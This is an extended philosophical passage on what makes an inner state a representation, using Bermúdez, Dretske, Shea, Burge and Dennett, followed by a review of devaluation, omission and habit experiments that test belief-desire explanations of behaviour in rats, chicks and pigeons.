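A signal can therefore pass through the nervous system and produce useful behaviour without representing anything. One way to say what is missing is that a representation has a correctness condition, meaning that there is some way the world has to be for it to be right. Bermúdez (1998), in *The Paradox of Self-Consciousness*, accepts this as an account of what content is, but points out that it doesn't help us find out whether a given state has any. We can easily write a correctness condition for the rings of a tree: they are correct if there are as many rings as years. But the rings carry information about the tree's age only because a law of growth connects the two, and if the connection never fails, the rings can't be wrong. (Real trees sometimes skip a ring, but then it is the forester who makes a mistake.)

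Bermúdez proposes that a state counts as a representation only if it meets four conditions:

- It helps to explain behaviour where no law connects what the creature senses with what it does.
- It works together with the creature's other states, including its motives.
- It has parts that can also occur in other representations.
- It can misrepresent.

The condition about laws excludes the knee jerk. It also excludes a creature that always moves away from a certain stimulus, because we can explain each movement by saying that the stimulus occurred and the creature is built to respond to it. We don't need to add that the creature represented whatever caused the stimulus.

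Bermúdez thinks the condition excludes some learned behaviour too. If a tone regularly comes before food, hungry rats learn to approach the food tray when they hear it. They may represent the food and represent approaching as the way to get it, or repeated pairing may simply have connected the tone with the approach. Experimenters can separate these explanations by cancelling the food whenever the rat approaches during the tone. A rat that approached because it represented approaching as a way to get food should stop, but in Holland's 1979 experiments the rats kept approaching. This is good evidence that they weren't driven by a representation of what approaching achieves. They might still have represented food as being on its way and felt drawn to the tray, without representing the effect of their own movements.

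Bermúdez is concerned with laws that link the stimulus alone to the response. The laws of physics might still determine what an animal does next, given the stimulus and the entire state of its brain, and this would be as true of people as of rats. The absence of a law linking stimulus to response is not enough, because a thermostat with a loose wire also responds unpredictably to temperature. His other conditions specify what must be responsible for the variation in response.

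One source of variation is that representations work together. An animal may leave its shelter because it detects no predator and is hungry, although nothing new has stimulated it. What it represents now also depends on what it has stored from the past. A belief in particular must be open to change when it conflicts with newer information, and must combine with desires to produce action or with fears to prevent it. Bermúdez uses this to criticise the idea in Bennett's 1976 book that an animal "registers" a fact if its sensory state is enough like states in which its acting on that fact would be no coincidence. A dog that has learned to salivate at a tone would count as registering a fact, even if it salivated every time and the tone affected nothing else.

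Early vision is an awkward case for anyone who requires representations to work with an animal's other states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003), theories of vision include states that mark sharp changes in light intensity, which later stages use to find the edges of objects. These states operate independently of what the person believes, but they do work with other states inside the visual system. We could therefore say that they meet the requirement within the visual system but not for the person as a whole. Some philosophers, including John McDowell and Searle, think that such states have content only in an "as if" sense. Knowledge can, however, affect perception as a whole. In one experiment, people adjusted the colour of a pictured banana until it looked grey to them, but the colour they chose was slightly blue. When the banana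 was actually grey, it looked a little yellow to them, apparently because they knew what colour bananas are.

The requirement of structure excludes an alarm signal whose only possible effect is flight. Bermúdez imagines an animal that sees food in the open with a predator within striking distance. Unless it simply eats because there is food or runs because there is a predator, it has to work out whether it can reach the food unnoticed and escape afterwards. To do this, it must distinguish the food, the predator and their positions, and combine each with what it has learned on other occasions.

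Bermúdez does not require the parts to combine freely. The philosopher Gareth Evans held that anyone who can think that one thing is red and another is round can also think that the first is round and the second red. Bermúdez accepts this as a standard for thoughts made up of concepts, but argues that animals and infants can represent things without meeting it, because their surroundings and needs limit which combinations are possible.

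If animals could not misrepresent their surroundings, we could always explain their behaviour by how things are, and would never need to mention how the animal takes them to be. Bermúdez draws on Jerry Fodor to explain how misrepresentation arises. A receptor can respond directly to a particular colour or chemical, but there could hardly be a receptor for being a predator, so an animal has to infer that something is a predator from the properties its receptors do detect. Because predators and harmless animals share many of those properties, the inference will sometimes be mistaken.

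Meeks (2001), in *How Primitive is Self-Consciousness?*, argues that this condition causes trouble for one of Bermúdez's examples, the inner sense of how our limbs are arranged. Bermúdez holds that this sense can't mislead us about whose limbs they are, since it carries information only about our own. So if it misrepresents anything, it must be the arrangement, as when a blindfolded person feels her elbow moving when it is still because an experimenter is vibrating the tendon of her upper arm. But Meeks thinks that a state could be right about whose body it is and wrong about the arrangement only if it had separate parts for the subject and for what it attributes to the subject, and such a state begins to look like a thought made up of concepts. Meeks's argument therefore threatens Bermúdez's sharp line between creatures with and without concepts more than it threatens his account of representation.

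### When content does explanatory work

A state might have content that has no effect on anything. Fred Dretske's example is a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The word she is singing has a meaning, but the glass would have broken whatever it meant. If the content of our inner states were like the meaning of her word, we would have beliefs, but they would not explain what we do.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske tried to show how the content of an inner state could make a difference to behaviour. Suppose a young bird eats a striped caterpillar and falls ill. One of its brain states occurs when such caterpillars are in view, and so indicates that one is there. Because the state indicates this, turning away when it occurs would protect the bird from eating another, and learning connects the state to turning away. From then on, the state makes the bird turn away partly because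 it indicated striped caterpillars during learning. The state has also acquired the function of indicating them, so it misrepresents if a harmless lookalike triggers it.

A thermostat fails this test, although engineers also chose its metal strip because the strip's shape indicates temperature. For Dretske, the strip has only the function that people have given it. He also told Dennett in a letter that he didn't think there could be any innate beliefs, since beliefs explain learned behaviour. He allowed that a machine might acquire states with content of their own, but not that it could leave the factory with them. Dennett objected by citing the newly hatched cuckoo, which rolls the other eggs out of the nest. There is a reason for this behaviour even if the chick is unaware of it, and Dennett thought such a reason could belong to the animal itself to a greater or lesser degree.

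Fodor raised a more technical difficulty. On Dretske's account, the bird's state gets its content during a period of learning, and can be wrong only afterwards. If a lookalike triggers the state during that period, the lookalike is just one of the things the state is coming to indicate. Fodor asked, in effect, what determines when the learning period ends. A gradual end, like that of childhood, is not a serious problem. The greater difficulty is that the bird's training may be consistent with two contents, "striped caterpillar" and "striped caterpillar or lookalike", and Dretske needs a reason to choose the narrower one.

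William Ramsey asks what a state must do to be worth calling a representation. A gun's firing pin moves reliably when someone pulls the trigger, and the gunmaker chose it for that reason, but it only passes the movement on and represents nothing. According to *Metaphor and Truth*, Tonneau's (2011) review of Ramsey's *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey accepts only the kind of structured representation that the computational theory of mind assumes. He considers much of what other theories call representation closer to a receptor or a link in a chain of causes. A map, unlike a firing pin, lets a traveller try out a route before taking a step, because the relations between its marks match the relations between places. An inner state that an animal used in this way would pass Ramsey's test, but Dretske's bird seems to have only a caterpillar detector connected to its muscles.

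Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, suggests starting from models in psychology and neuroscience that already make good predictions, and asking what gives the states in each model their content. He expects more than one answer. Shea argues that misrepresentation explains why something later goes wrong, often in behaviour, and that correct representation explains why things go well. An owl that catches a vole, for example, succeeds because it correctly represented where the vole was. Not every effect of an inner state counts as a success or failure, and Shea leaves it to the theorist to identify those that do. The owl also casts a shadow when it pounces, but where the shadow falls is neither a success nor a failure.

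This kind of explanation could be empty. If we define what the owl's state represents as whatever has to be true for its pounce to succeed, then saying that the pounce succeeded because the state was correct means only that it succeeded because the conditions for success were met. Peter Godfrey-Smith raised this objection against theories that define content by success. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* defends such theories, arguing that the contents they attribute do make good explanations of success available. Shea's remedy is to require that the state also carry information about the condition it represents. We can then explain how the owl came to do the right thing. The vole's rustling put the owl in a state that varied with the vole's position, and that state directed the pounce.

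Tyler Burge instead argues in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that perception, and with it representation, begins with perceptual constancy, the ability to perceive a property as the same while its effect on the senses changes. A white plate at dusk may send less light to the eye than a grey one did at noon, but it still looks white. A friend who walks away doesn't seem to shrink, although her image on the retina does. This ability lets a system separate what is out there from what is happening at its own surface. Without it, the system is only registering stimulation, however useful its responses are.

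Like Stich, Burge objects that useful states need not be accurate, so biological usefulness can't explain accuracy. Many animals have nerve circuits that are sensitive to patterns with vertical symmetry. Valentino Braitenberg explained this by saying that before people built things like church fronts, almost nothing had this symmetry except another animal facing the viewer. A fish that prepares to flee from every such pattern will often be wrong, but this may still be its best design, because a slower, more careful detector would sometimes let it be eaten. Shea could answer that each needless flight is a small failure, which the fish's mistake explains.

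Researchers would therefore investigate different things depending on which of the four accounts they followed, and a state could easily pass one account's test and fail another's. Those following Dretske would examine how a state came to control behaviour, and those following Ramsey would examine how the system uses it. Those following Burge would study how perception deals with changing stimulation, and those following Shea would study whether accurate representation explains successful behaviour.

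### Bacteria, frogs and ants

Some aquatic bacteria contain chains of magnetic crystals that align them with the earth's magnetic field like compass needles. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards, so bacteria that swim north along it also swim down, away from water with too much oxygen for them. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria may follow its field up into water that can kill them. Dretske made this a standard example by asking whether the bacteria misrepresented where the safe water is or correctly registered the direction of the local field.

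They have probably done neither, since there is little reason to think that the crystals represent anything. A dead cell lines up with the field too. Real magnetic bacteria also respond to oxygen, which makes them less simple than the philosophers' version, but the crystals and a working tail are enough to explain the magnet's effect. On Bermúdez's conditions, this is a fixed response that needs no representation. The crystals are a mere relay by Ramsey's standard, they achieve no constancy, and no learning gave them their role. Shea's approach gives the most support to the view that the crystals represent something, because natural selection presumably kept them for leading the bacteria to safe water, and the magnet makes them fail at that. But the fact that the field near a magnet doesn't point to safe water already explains the failure, and we can't predict anything more by adding that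 the crystals are wrong about oxygen.

The frog is a harder case. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin et al., 1959) described fibres from the frog's eye that respond to small dark objects moving across its view. The frog snaps at such objects, which are usually insects, but it will also snap at a lead pellet tossed past it. If the signal from the eye means "fly", the signal was wrong, but if it means "small dark moving thing", the signal was right and the frog went wrong later. We could keep adding alternatives ("fly, or pellet, or bee") until nothing the frog snapped at would count as a mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and it applies to Dretske's bird too.

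The better reading depends partly on what we want to explain. "Small dark moving thing" explains why the frog snapped at the pellet, but not why snapping usually keeps frogs alive or why a frog with a stomach full of lead is in trouble. To explain those facts we have to mention food, so Shea's approach favours a content that includes it. This leaves open Stich's question of exactly what a frog should believe, which perhaps nothing settles.

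Frogs and toads are also less mechanical than the stock example suggests. After a sting or two, toads learn to refuse bumblebees, even though the bees move across their view as before, so the response depends on a stored result of earlier meals as well as on the image. Experiments have found that, within a certain range of distances, frogs and toads choose prey by its actual size rather than the size of its image on the retina. This is a form of perceptual constancy, so on Burge's account it is reasonable to say that frogs represent, though on Ramsey's the same fibres may still be only detectors.

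Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* provide the strongest of the three cases. They wander in search of food and then run more or less straight home. They get the direction from the sky, but they also need some record of how far they have gone. Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf (2006), in *The Ant Odometer*, trained ants to walk along a straight channel from their nest to a feeder 10 metres away. They then moved the ants from the feeder to a parallel channel that was longer and had no nest. The ants set off in the direction that would have led home from the feeder. After about 10 metres, where the nest would have been if nobody had moved them, they began to search back and forth.

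At the feeder, the researchers then glued bristles to some ants' legs as stilts and shortened the legs of others. Ants on stilts ran about 15 metres before they began to search, while ants with shortened legs ran less than 6 metres. Their strides had changed length, and the results suggest that both groups began to search after roughly as many steps as they had taken on the way out. When ants later walked in both directions on their altered legs, they again searched at about the right distance.

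The second channel contained no cue to where the ants should stop. Three ants in the same spot, with the same view, would run different distances depending on the journey they had made and the legs they now had. To predict where an ant will search, we have to mention a state inside it that varies with the distance it has walked. This state can be wrong, and we can explain the size of the error if the state is a record of the distance home. It also has parts, since the ant combines a direction with a distance and can pair either with many values of the other. The ant therefore plausibly meets all four of Bermúdez's conditions, although its record can be combined in far fewer ways than a person's thoughts can.

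The ant's record also differs from a relay, which passes on what is happening now. The record stands in for a nest the ant can't see, and it keeps guiding the ant after a researcher has made it false. For Shea, an accurate record explains why an undisturbed ant gets home, and an inaccurate one explains why an ant on stilts walks 5 metres too far. The ant uses its count to decide when to stop, so the record is more than a counter like a car's mileage display, which plays no part in steering the car.

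Dretske and Burge would be harder to convince that the ant's record is a representation. For Dretske, the difficulty is that evolution gave the record its role, not the ant's own learning, although the record's value is new on every journey. For Burge, it is that counting steps doesn't involve perceptual constancy, since the ant is tracking its own movement and not recognising one property under different conditions. This may be a reason to doubt that all representation begins with perception. We could also use a different word for what the ant has, but we would still need the record to explain where it searches.

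### The vending machine that moved to Panama

In each of these cases we relied on some idea of what the state is supposed to do. Dennett tested that idea with an American vending machine that accepts quarters. When someone inserts a quarter, the machine goes into a physical state, Q, and releases a drink. A metal slug of the right size and weight can also put the machine into Q, and we would then say the machine had made a mistake.

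Suppose the owners send the machine to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck Panamanian quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and a standard vending machine can't distinguish the two coins. The machine still goes into the same physical state for the same physical reasons. But its job is now to accept quarter-balboas, so accepting a US quarter is now a mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

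Following Ruth Millikan, Dennett says that what the machine's state Q represents in Panama depends on selection. If the holder of the Panamanian soft-drink franchise chose the machine because it can detect quarter-balboas, then Q's function is to detect them from the first coin onwards. If the machine arrived by mistake, its first Q in Panama means nothing, although somebody may soon notice how useful the machine is and start using it to detect them. Dennett also imagines giving the machine a counter, which stands at 1,435,792 after ten years of service and which nobody resets before the flight, but it is hard to see how the count could settle whether the first coin in Panama counts as one more quarter or as the machine's first quarter-balboa.

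Natural selection can settle what counts as a correct response, as the franchise holder does. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Mental Representation* credits Millikan's 1984 book with the first full version of the view that we should understand representations by their biological function. If a mechanism in early vision evolved to detect edges, its state is correct when it responds to the edge of an object and wrong when it responds to a shadow that looks like one. This view has the same weakness as Wright's account of goals, since the states of an accidental copy of an animal, which has no evolutionary history, could not at first be right or wrong. Shea accepts this, but holds that the states can gain functions once the copy's behaviour has had time to help it survive or learn.

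Searle and others would agree with everything Dennett says about the machine, because they think its states have only derived intentionality, like a written note. They disagree with him about people. Dennett imagines that a man called Jones is taken, without knowing it, to a planet with animals that only a trained biologist could tell from horses. When Jones looks at one, he might wrongly believe that he sees a horse or rightly believe that he sees one of the local animals. Many philosophers feel that there must be a fact about which he believes, even if we can't discover it. Dennett sees no need for a deeper fact here, or about what Searle really believed, because he thinks that selection designed us much as engineers designed the machine.

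State Q only leads the machine to accept a coin, whereas Jones's state is connected to his memories of riding, his knowledge that horses have foals and his plans for the afternoon. This difference matters because each connection rules out some interpretations, as with Dennett's improved thermostat. But all the connections together may still leave more than one interpretation open, and in Jones's case they apparently do.

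The machine also gives us reason to doubt what Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, calls the "received view". On this view, cognitive theories explain behaviour by states that have their content essentially, so that a state with a different content would be a state of a different type. But an engineer can explain how the machine works in the same way in both countries, in terms of weight, diameter and metal. She needs to mention quarters or quarter-balboas only to explain why the machine is there and when it has gone wrong. Egan treats content as a gloss on a theory of the mechanism, which helps us to see how the mechanism serves the animal. Her view is closer to Shea's than it may sound, because both connect content with an interest in how well a system copes with its surroundings, although for Shea this makes content part of the explanation.

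### From representation to belief

An ant on stilts has a false record of the distance to its nest. We could say that it believes the nest is further away than it is, but the record differs from an ordinary belief in two respects.

One difference between a belief and the record an ant uses to navigate is the range of their known uses. A hiker who believes that her camp is a mile to the north can use this belief to go there, to avoid the place if she has quarrelled with her friends, to direct a stranger, or to work out whether anyone will hear her shout. Her belief is not tied to any particular action. The ant's record steers it home and may help it return to good feeding places, but we know of few other uses for it.

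The other requirement concerns what can change the inner state. If someone drove the hiker ten miles along the road, she would stop trusting her count of paces, even if she slept through the drive and only heard about it later. The ant can't correct its record after being carried or given longer legs. Other information does have some effect, since desert ants also learn landmarks near the nest and can follow these instead. So the ant's record meets both requirements slightly, and a belief meets them much more fully.

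Some states in our own heads fall short, like the ant's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, linguists explain our grasp of grammar by rules that we represent without being aware of them. These rules differ from beliefs because they have no inferential connection to the rest of what we think. Lack of awareness isn't the difference, since we also have many beliefs that we aren't aware of at a given moment, such as that the earth goes round the sun. A linguist might be convinced that if people follow a certain rule, her rival's theory is wrong. Even if her own brain uses that rule whenever she speaks, she can't conclude from this that her rival is wrong.

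Philosophers disagree about how many connections a belief needs, because they disagree about what it takes to have a concept. Some require only the ability to tell one kind of thing from others. Others, including Bermúdez, require the ability to give reasons, which he thinks depends on language. He therefore credits animals and infants with "protobeliefs", which can be true or false and combine with desires, but whose parts recombine only in limited ways. Meeks replies that if protobeliefs have parts and support simple inferences, their parts might as well be called concepts. He thinks Bermúdez requires too much, since young children draw sensible conclusions about which things have internal organs well before they can identify their reasons as reasons.

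The disagreement also affects how we describe a belief. Some philosophers have doubted that a dog barking up at a branch believes that a *squirrel* ran up the tree, because people connect squirrels with things that a dog knows nothing about, such as their kinship with rats. Allen (2001), in *Intentionality: Natural and Artificial*, answers that we can compare what dogs and people can tell apart, then describe the dog's belief in our own words while stating which of our associations dogs lack. The description may become long-winded, but we would have the same trouble describing a small child's belief about the bank.

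People hold on to beliefs against the evidence, so being answerable to other information can't mean always changing in response to it. A familiar visual illusion helps show how beliefs differ from the way things look. Two lines of equal length look unequal if one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has them pointing inwards. They still look unequal to someone who has measured them, because the measurement doesn't reach the part of her visual system that compares them. But she no longer believes they are unequal, and if she has to cut a piece of wire to match each line, she will cut two of the same length.

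## Tests of belief and desire in animals

A hungry rat presses a lever, and a pellet of food drops into a tray. Within a few sessions the rat is pressing steadily. We might say that it presses because it wants food and believes that pressing will produce some, but the American psychologist Edward Thorndike would have explained this differently. In the 1890s he shut cats in boxes with food in view outside. Each box opened only if the cat performed a particular action, such as pulling a string. At first a cat would claw, bite and squeeze at everything, but over repeated trials the useless movements died away and it escaped faster. Thorndike concluded that the cat did not understand how its movement led to its release. According to his Law of Effect, a satisfying result strengthens the link between a situation and what the animal has just done there, so that the situation sets off the same movement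 more readily next time. Blaisdell (2008) explains in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* that, on this theory, the result strengthens the link but is not part of what the animal learns.

Both explanations predict that the rat will press more, so seeing it press more doesn't help us choose between them. Morgan's canon would favour Thorndike's, but only until someone finds a situation in which the two predict different behaviour.

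In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a way to create such situations, and they defended it five years later in *Folk Psychology Won’t Go Away* (1995). On their view, an animal's action warrants belief-desire explanation only if experiments show that it depends on two things:

- a belief that the action causes a certain outcome;
- a desire for that outcome.

Researchers can test for the desire by changing how much the animal wants the outcome without changing what it has learned about the action. They can test for the belief by changing what the action achieves while keeping the outcome as attractive as before.

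### Spoiling the reward

Edward Tolman, who thought that animals act for a purpose, ran an early experiment of the first kind. His rats learned to run through a maze to a box of bran mash. On the tenth trial they found a sunflower seed, which rats like less, and on the eleventh they ran more slowly. It looks as though they had expected mash and no longer did. But Thorndike could reply that the poorer reward had weakened the link between the maze and running. To rule out this explanation, an experimenter has to change the value of the reward without letting the animal's action lead to the changed reward.

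Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food regardless of what they did. The rats received the two foods on separate days in one experiment and alternately within each session in another. The researchers then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had pressed for, and gave a control group an aversion to the free food. Researchers usually create such an aversion by letting a rat eat the food and then injecting the rat with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. When the rats could press the lever again, but received no food for it, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group in both experiments.

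The control group matters because illness might make a rat less active, or make it dislike everything connected with the experiment. Rats in both groups had developed an aversion to a food they knew from training, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The groups differed in whether pressing had produced that food.

Testing without reward excludes Thorndike's explanation. If pellets had arrived, a rat could have pressed, tasted one, disliked it and pressed less as a result. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) report this effect in rats that worked for sugar again after some had been made averse to it. The averse rats started at about the same rate as the others and then quickly fell behind. In Adams and Dickinson's test there was nothing to taste. Pressing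 tends to decline in any animal when it stops producing food, but this affects both groups, so it can't explain the difference between them.

The averse rats must have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing the lever brings this food and that the food is now disgusting. Neither alone is a reason to press less. The control rats kept pressing a lever that no longer delivered anything, so if they pressed because they believed it would bring food, their belief was false.

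In 1985, Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla trained each rat to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sugar solution and the other for food pellets. After they paired one reward with illness, the rat cut back on the action that had earned it, but not on the other. Balleine and Dickinson found a similar effect when they satisfied rats' appetite for a reward. They trained rats to press one lever for a salt-flavoured solution and another for a lemon-flavoured one, then let them feed freely on one of the solutions for an hour. In a test without reward, the rats pressed that solution's lever less than the other. They had evidently learned which lever produced which flavour, and not merely that both were worth pressing.

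A rat that has gone off sugar might still press a lever less without having any belief about pressing. Perhaps the lever reminds it of sugar, so the rat now finds the lever less attractive and spends less time near it. In 1996 Dickinson and colleagues addressed this possibility by giving rats a single rod that they could push one way for one food and the other way for another. Rats that had eaten their fill of one food made fewer pushes in the direction that had earned it. The rod was the same object whichever way they pushed it, so its attractiveness can't explain the difference.

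### Breaking the link between action and outcome

An animal that acts because it believes the action causes an outcome should stop when the action no longer makes the outcome more likely. Suppose a rat has a one in ten chance of getting a pellet in any second when it presses a lever, and otherwise gets nothing. An experimenter then adds free pellets, so that the rat has the same chance in any second when it does not press. Food follows each press as often as before, so on a simple reading of the Law of Effect the rat should keep pressing. But a rat that wants food and can tell that pressing no longer brings it any extra should stop pressing.

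Rats press a lever less when the food it earns also arrives free. Colwill and Rescorla (1986) gave rats a lever and a chain that earned different rewards, and also delivered one of the rewards free. The rats did less of the action that earned the free reward and kept up the other. In some other experiments both actions declined, but the one that earned the free reward declined more. This is good evidence that rats register what each action contributes, although free sugar may also reduce a rat's appetite for sugar, which would have a similar effect.

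In an omission schedule, the animal's response cancels the food. Holland's rats failed this kind of test when they kept approaching the food tray even though this cancelled the food. So the same species can pass a test with one kind of behaviour and fail with another. We can find out whether a rat presses a lever or approaches a tray because of what it believes the action will achieve, but we can't settle whether rats act on beliefs in general.

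A bare association between a response and an outcome would not explain the results, although psychologists often describe what the successful rats have learned in this way, and *association* sounds much more modest than *belief*. *GOALIATH*, which presents a more recent theory of goal-directed behaviour, suggests that Heyes and Dickinson's two criteria involve unnecessary theoretical assumptions. But if pressing merely called sugar to mind, a rat would think of sugar once it had started to press, and wanting sugar would not make it start. The rat needs something that connects wanting an outcome with doing what produces it, and a belief that pressing causes sugar to appear would supply that connection.

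An associationist could add a link in the other direction, from the thought of sugar to pressing, and make its influence depend on how much the rat currently values sugar. But this inner state would then function much like a belief. It would represent a connection in the world, could be wrong about it, and would produce different behaviour when combined with different desires. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) uses the terms in roughly this way, with belief-like states representing what is most probable and desire-like states representing what is most valuable. The rat's state may still be far less versatile than a hiker's belief about where her camp is, and, as Butterfill pointed out, the rat need not be aware of its reasons.

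### Rats that have to learn what they want

A researcher testing whether an animal's behaviour depends on a desire can easily be misled. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of rats trained to press a lever for sugar solution while hungry, then made thirsty instead. We would expect thirst to change how much the rats want the solution, and therefore how much they press. If their pressing did not change, a researcher might conclude that it did not depend on a desire. But Dickinson and Dawson had found that thirst changes rats' pressing only if they have already had a chance to consume the sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty.

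Balleine found the same with hunger in 1992. According to *Animal emotion*, he trained rats that were not short of food to press for a novel food, either high-protein pellets or a starchy solution. Making them hungry did not increase their pressing, because they had never eaten these foods when hungry and did not know how much better they would be. Rats that had already tried the food while hungry did press more. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* also reports that hungry rats that became less hungry went on pressing at the same rate unless they had tried the pellets when less hungry.

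Coming to dislike a food can also take two steps, falling ill after eating it and then tasting it again. In earlier experiments that Balleine and colleagues describe, thirsty rats pressed for sugar in a single session and then received an injection that made them ill, either at once or after a delay. The rats injected at once pressed less in the next test only if they had tasted the sugar again in the meantime, so the illness alone had not taught them that sugar was bad. Similarly, someone who was ill after eating oysters might still want them a month later. It would be reasonable for her to order them, even if she then found at the first mouthful that she couldn't bear them.

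These findings make it harder to say what a rat wants, but they support belief-desire explanation. Two equally thirsty rats can press at different rates because only one has found out what the reward is like when thirsty. Bodily needs alone therefore cannot explain the pressing. If they could, we could leave desires out of the explanation. Bennett required desires to stay fairly stable unless something observable changes them, and here the observable causes include the rat's experience of tasting the reward as well as its bodily needs.

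Rescorla's results in the 1990s seemed to conflict with this account. After a single bout of illness paired with one of two rewards, his rats did less of the action that had earned that reward, even though they had no chance to taste it again. Balleine and colleagues thought the apparatus might explain the difference. In their own earlier experiments, rats had to press a lever and then push a panel to reach the food. The aversion reduced panel-pushing immediately, but lever-pressing declined only after the rats tasted the food again. Rescorla's apparatus had no panel, so pressing the lever or pulling the chain was the last thing his rats did before reaching the food tray.

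To test this, the researchers trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order. Half had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and the other half had to press first. After one session with sugar as the reward, eight rats received the injection immediately and eight received it six hours later, which earlier work had found too late to put rats off the sugar. The next day, without any reward, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first just as much. In another experiment, all the rats were ill immediately after the sugar, and half then tasted it again. The extra taste reduced the first action but did not affect the second.

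Balleine and colleagues infer that a process like the one that makes a dog salivate at a tone influences the actions just before the food, while earlier actions depend on how good the food was when the animal last experienced it. If so, a single smooth sequence of movements can need two kinds of explanation.

*Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, an essay on the website LessWrong, discusses rats that had never been short of salt and had learned that a lever's appearance signalled a squirt of unpleasantly salty liquid. When researchers deprived them of salt, the rats were drawn to the lever almost at once, before tasting salt in their new state. Pressing the lever did not produce the liquid, so the rats were reacting to a signal rather than working for the liquid. Their behaviour therefore doesn't contradict the finding that rats have to learn the value of what they work for.

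### When an action becomes a habit

If we move an armchair, we may keep walking to its old corner for a week, even though we know the chair has gone and don't want to stand there. The familiar surroundings trigger the walk. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* defines habits as behaviour that may eventually get us to a goal but that we perform automatically, without the goal in mind.

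Rats can also keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. Christopher Adams found in the early 1980s that giving rats an aversion to the food reduced their pressing after moderate training but not after extensive training. The extensively trained rats refused the food when offered it but still pressed the lever that used to produce it. The two groups' pressing looks the same during training, but Heyes and Dickinson's criteria justify a belief-desire explanation only for the moderately trained rats, while Thorndike's account fits the extensively trained ones.

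Dickinson suggested in 1985 that habits form when an animal stops experiencing any connection between how often it responds and how much reward it gets. On this account, the way food is delivered affects whether a habit forms. If a rat earns a pellet for every 20 presses on average, it gets about one pellet every two minutes when it presses ten times a minute, and two pellets every minute when it presses 40 times. If instead a pellet becomes available about once a minute and the next press releases it, the rat gets about one a minute at either rate, so it has little chance to notice that pressing affects how much food it gets. Even under the first arrangement, a well-trained rat that always presses at the same rate never finds out what would happen if it stopped.

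An experiment by Klossek and colleagues in 2011 gives some support to this idea. Preschool children learned two actions that played different video clips. Some could choose between the actions during training, while others had only one available at a time. The children then watched one clip until they were bored with it. Afterwards, those who had been able to choose preferred the action for the other clip, while the rest performed both actions equally often. The researchers had made sure that both groups performed the actions equally often during training, so practice alone can't explain why only the children without a choice ignored the change in the clip's value.

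Researchers disagree about how reliably long training produces habits. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* calls the effect a "seminal finding" that others have repeatedly replicated in animals and people, and *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* also cites a long series of replications. Both use the effect to check computer models of how habits and goals interact. But in 2014 Corbit, Chieng and Balleine found that rats were still sensitive to the value of their reward after 16 sessions of training on the arrangement that should favour habits. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to induce habits in people. Sensitivity to the reward's value may not always come first, either. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* describes rats whose lever-pressing was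 insensitive to devaluation at the beginning, when they also pressed a lever on which they had never trained.

The uncertainty comes partly from the test itself. An experimenter identifies a habit by finding no difference between animals that want the reward and animals that don't, but a weak aversion or a small number of animals could produce the same result. Long practice is therefore not enough to show that an action has become a habit. We need good evidence that the animal no longer wants the reward and keeps working anyway.

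### The receding food cup

Approaching food seems an even more obvious sign of purpose than pressing a lever. In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) tested whether hungry chicks approached food because doing so brought them closer to it. He put 40 chicks, one at a time, in a straight runway with a familiar food cup that moved when they did. Twenty of them did well with a cup that moved in the same direction as the chick and half as far, so that a ten-centimetre step towards the cup closed the gap by five centimetres.

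For the other 20 chicks, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick but twice as far. If a chick stepped ten centimetres towards the cup, the cup retreated 20 centimetres and the gap widened by ten. If the chick stepped ten centimetres away, the cup followed by 20 centimetres and the gap narrowed by ten. These chicks had to walk away from the food to reach it, but they kept chasing the cup and so drove it away.

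A built-in tendency to approach things connected with food explains the chicks' behaviour better than a belief that approaching would bring them to food, because a chick acting on that belief should have reconsidered. Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, force-fed chicks from hatching, so the chicks had never got food or water by walking up to it. They still approached a light that came on before food or water and made feeding or drinking movements at it, but they did not do this to a light paired with sand. They could not have learned to approach by being rewarded for it.

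The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff suggested that Hershberger's chicks might have been acting on a belief. The chicks got food on some trials, perhaps 30 per cent, which might have been enough to maintain a belief that approaching works, just as an angler can keep believing in a favourite bait that usually fails. The chicks might never have discovered that walking away worked better. Long experience can also make people slow to abandon a method, so persistence alone is not strong evidence that an animal has no belief about what it is doing.

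Heyes and Dickinson answered with the example of a pigeon on an omission schedule. The pigeon had come to peck at a small light that always came on before food. Under the omission schedule, any peck cancelled the food. At first the pigeon pecked whenever the light came on, so no food came. The light gradually lost its attraction because food no longer followed it, and the pigeon stopped pecking. Food then followed the light again, the light regained its attraction, and the pigeon went back to pecking. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials, and Heyes and Dickinson say such cycles can often continue indefinitely.

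Allen and Bekoff's defence of the chicks doesn't work for this pigeon, because the pigeon did discover that not pecking brought food. If it had believed that pecking caused food, getting food without pecking should have counted against that belief and made it peck less. Instead, getting food this way made it start pecking again. We can predict each stage of the cycle by assuming that the bird pecks at whatever has recently signalled food. If we assumed that it pecked in order to get food, our prediction would be wrong at the point where pecking resumes.

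### The wasp and the cricket

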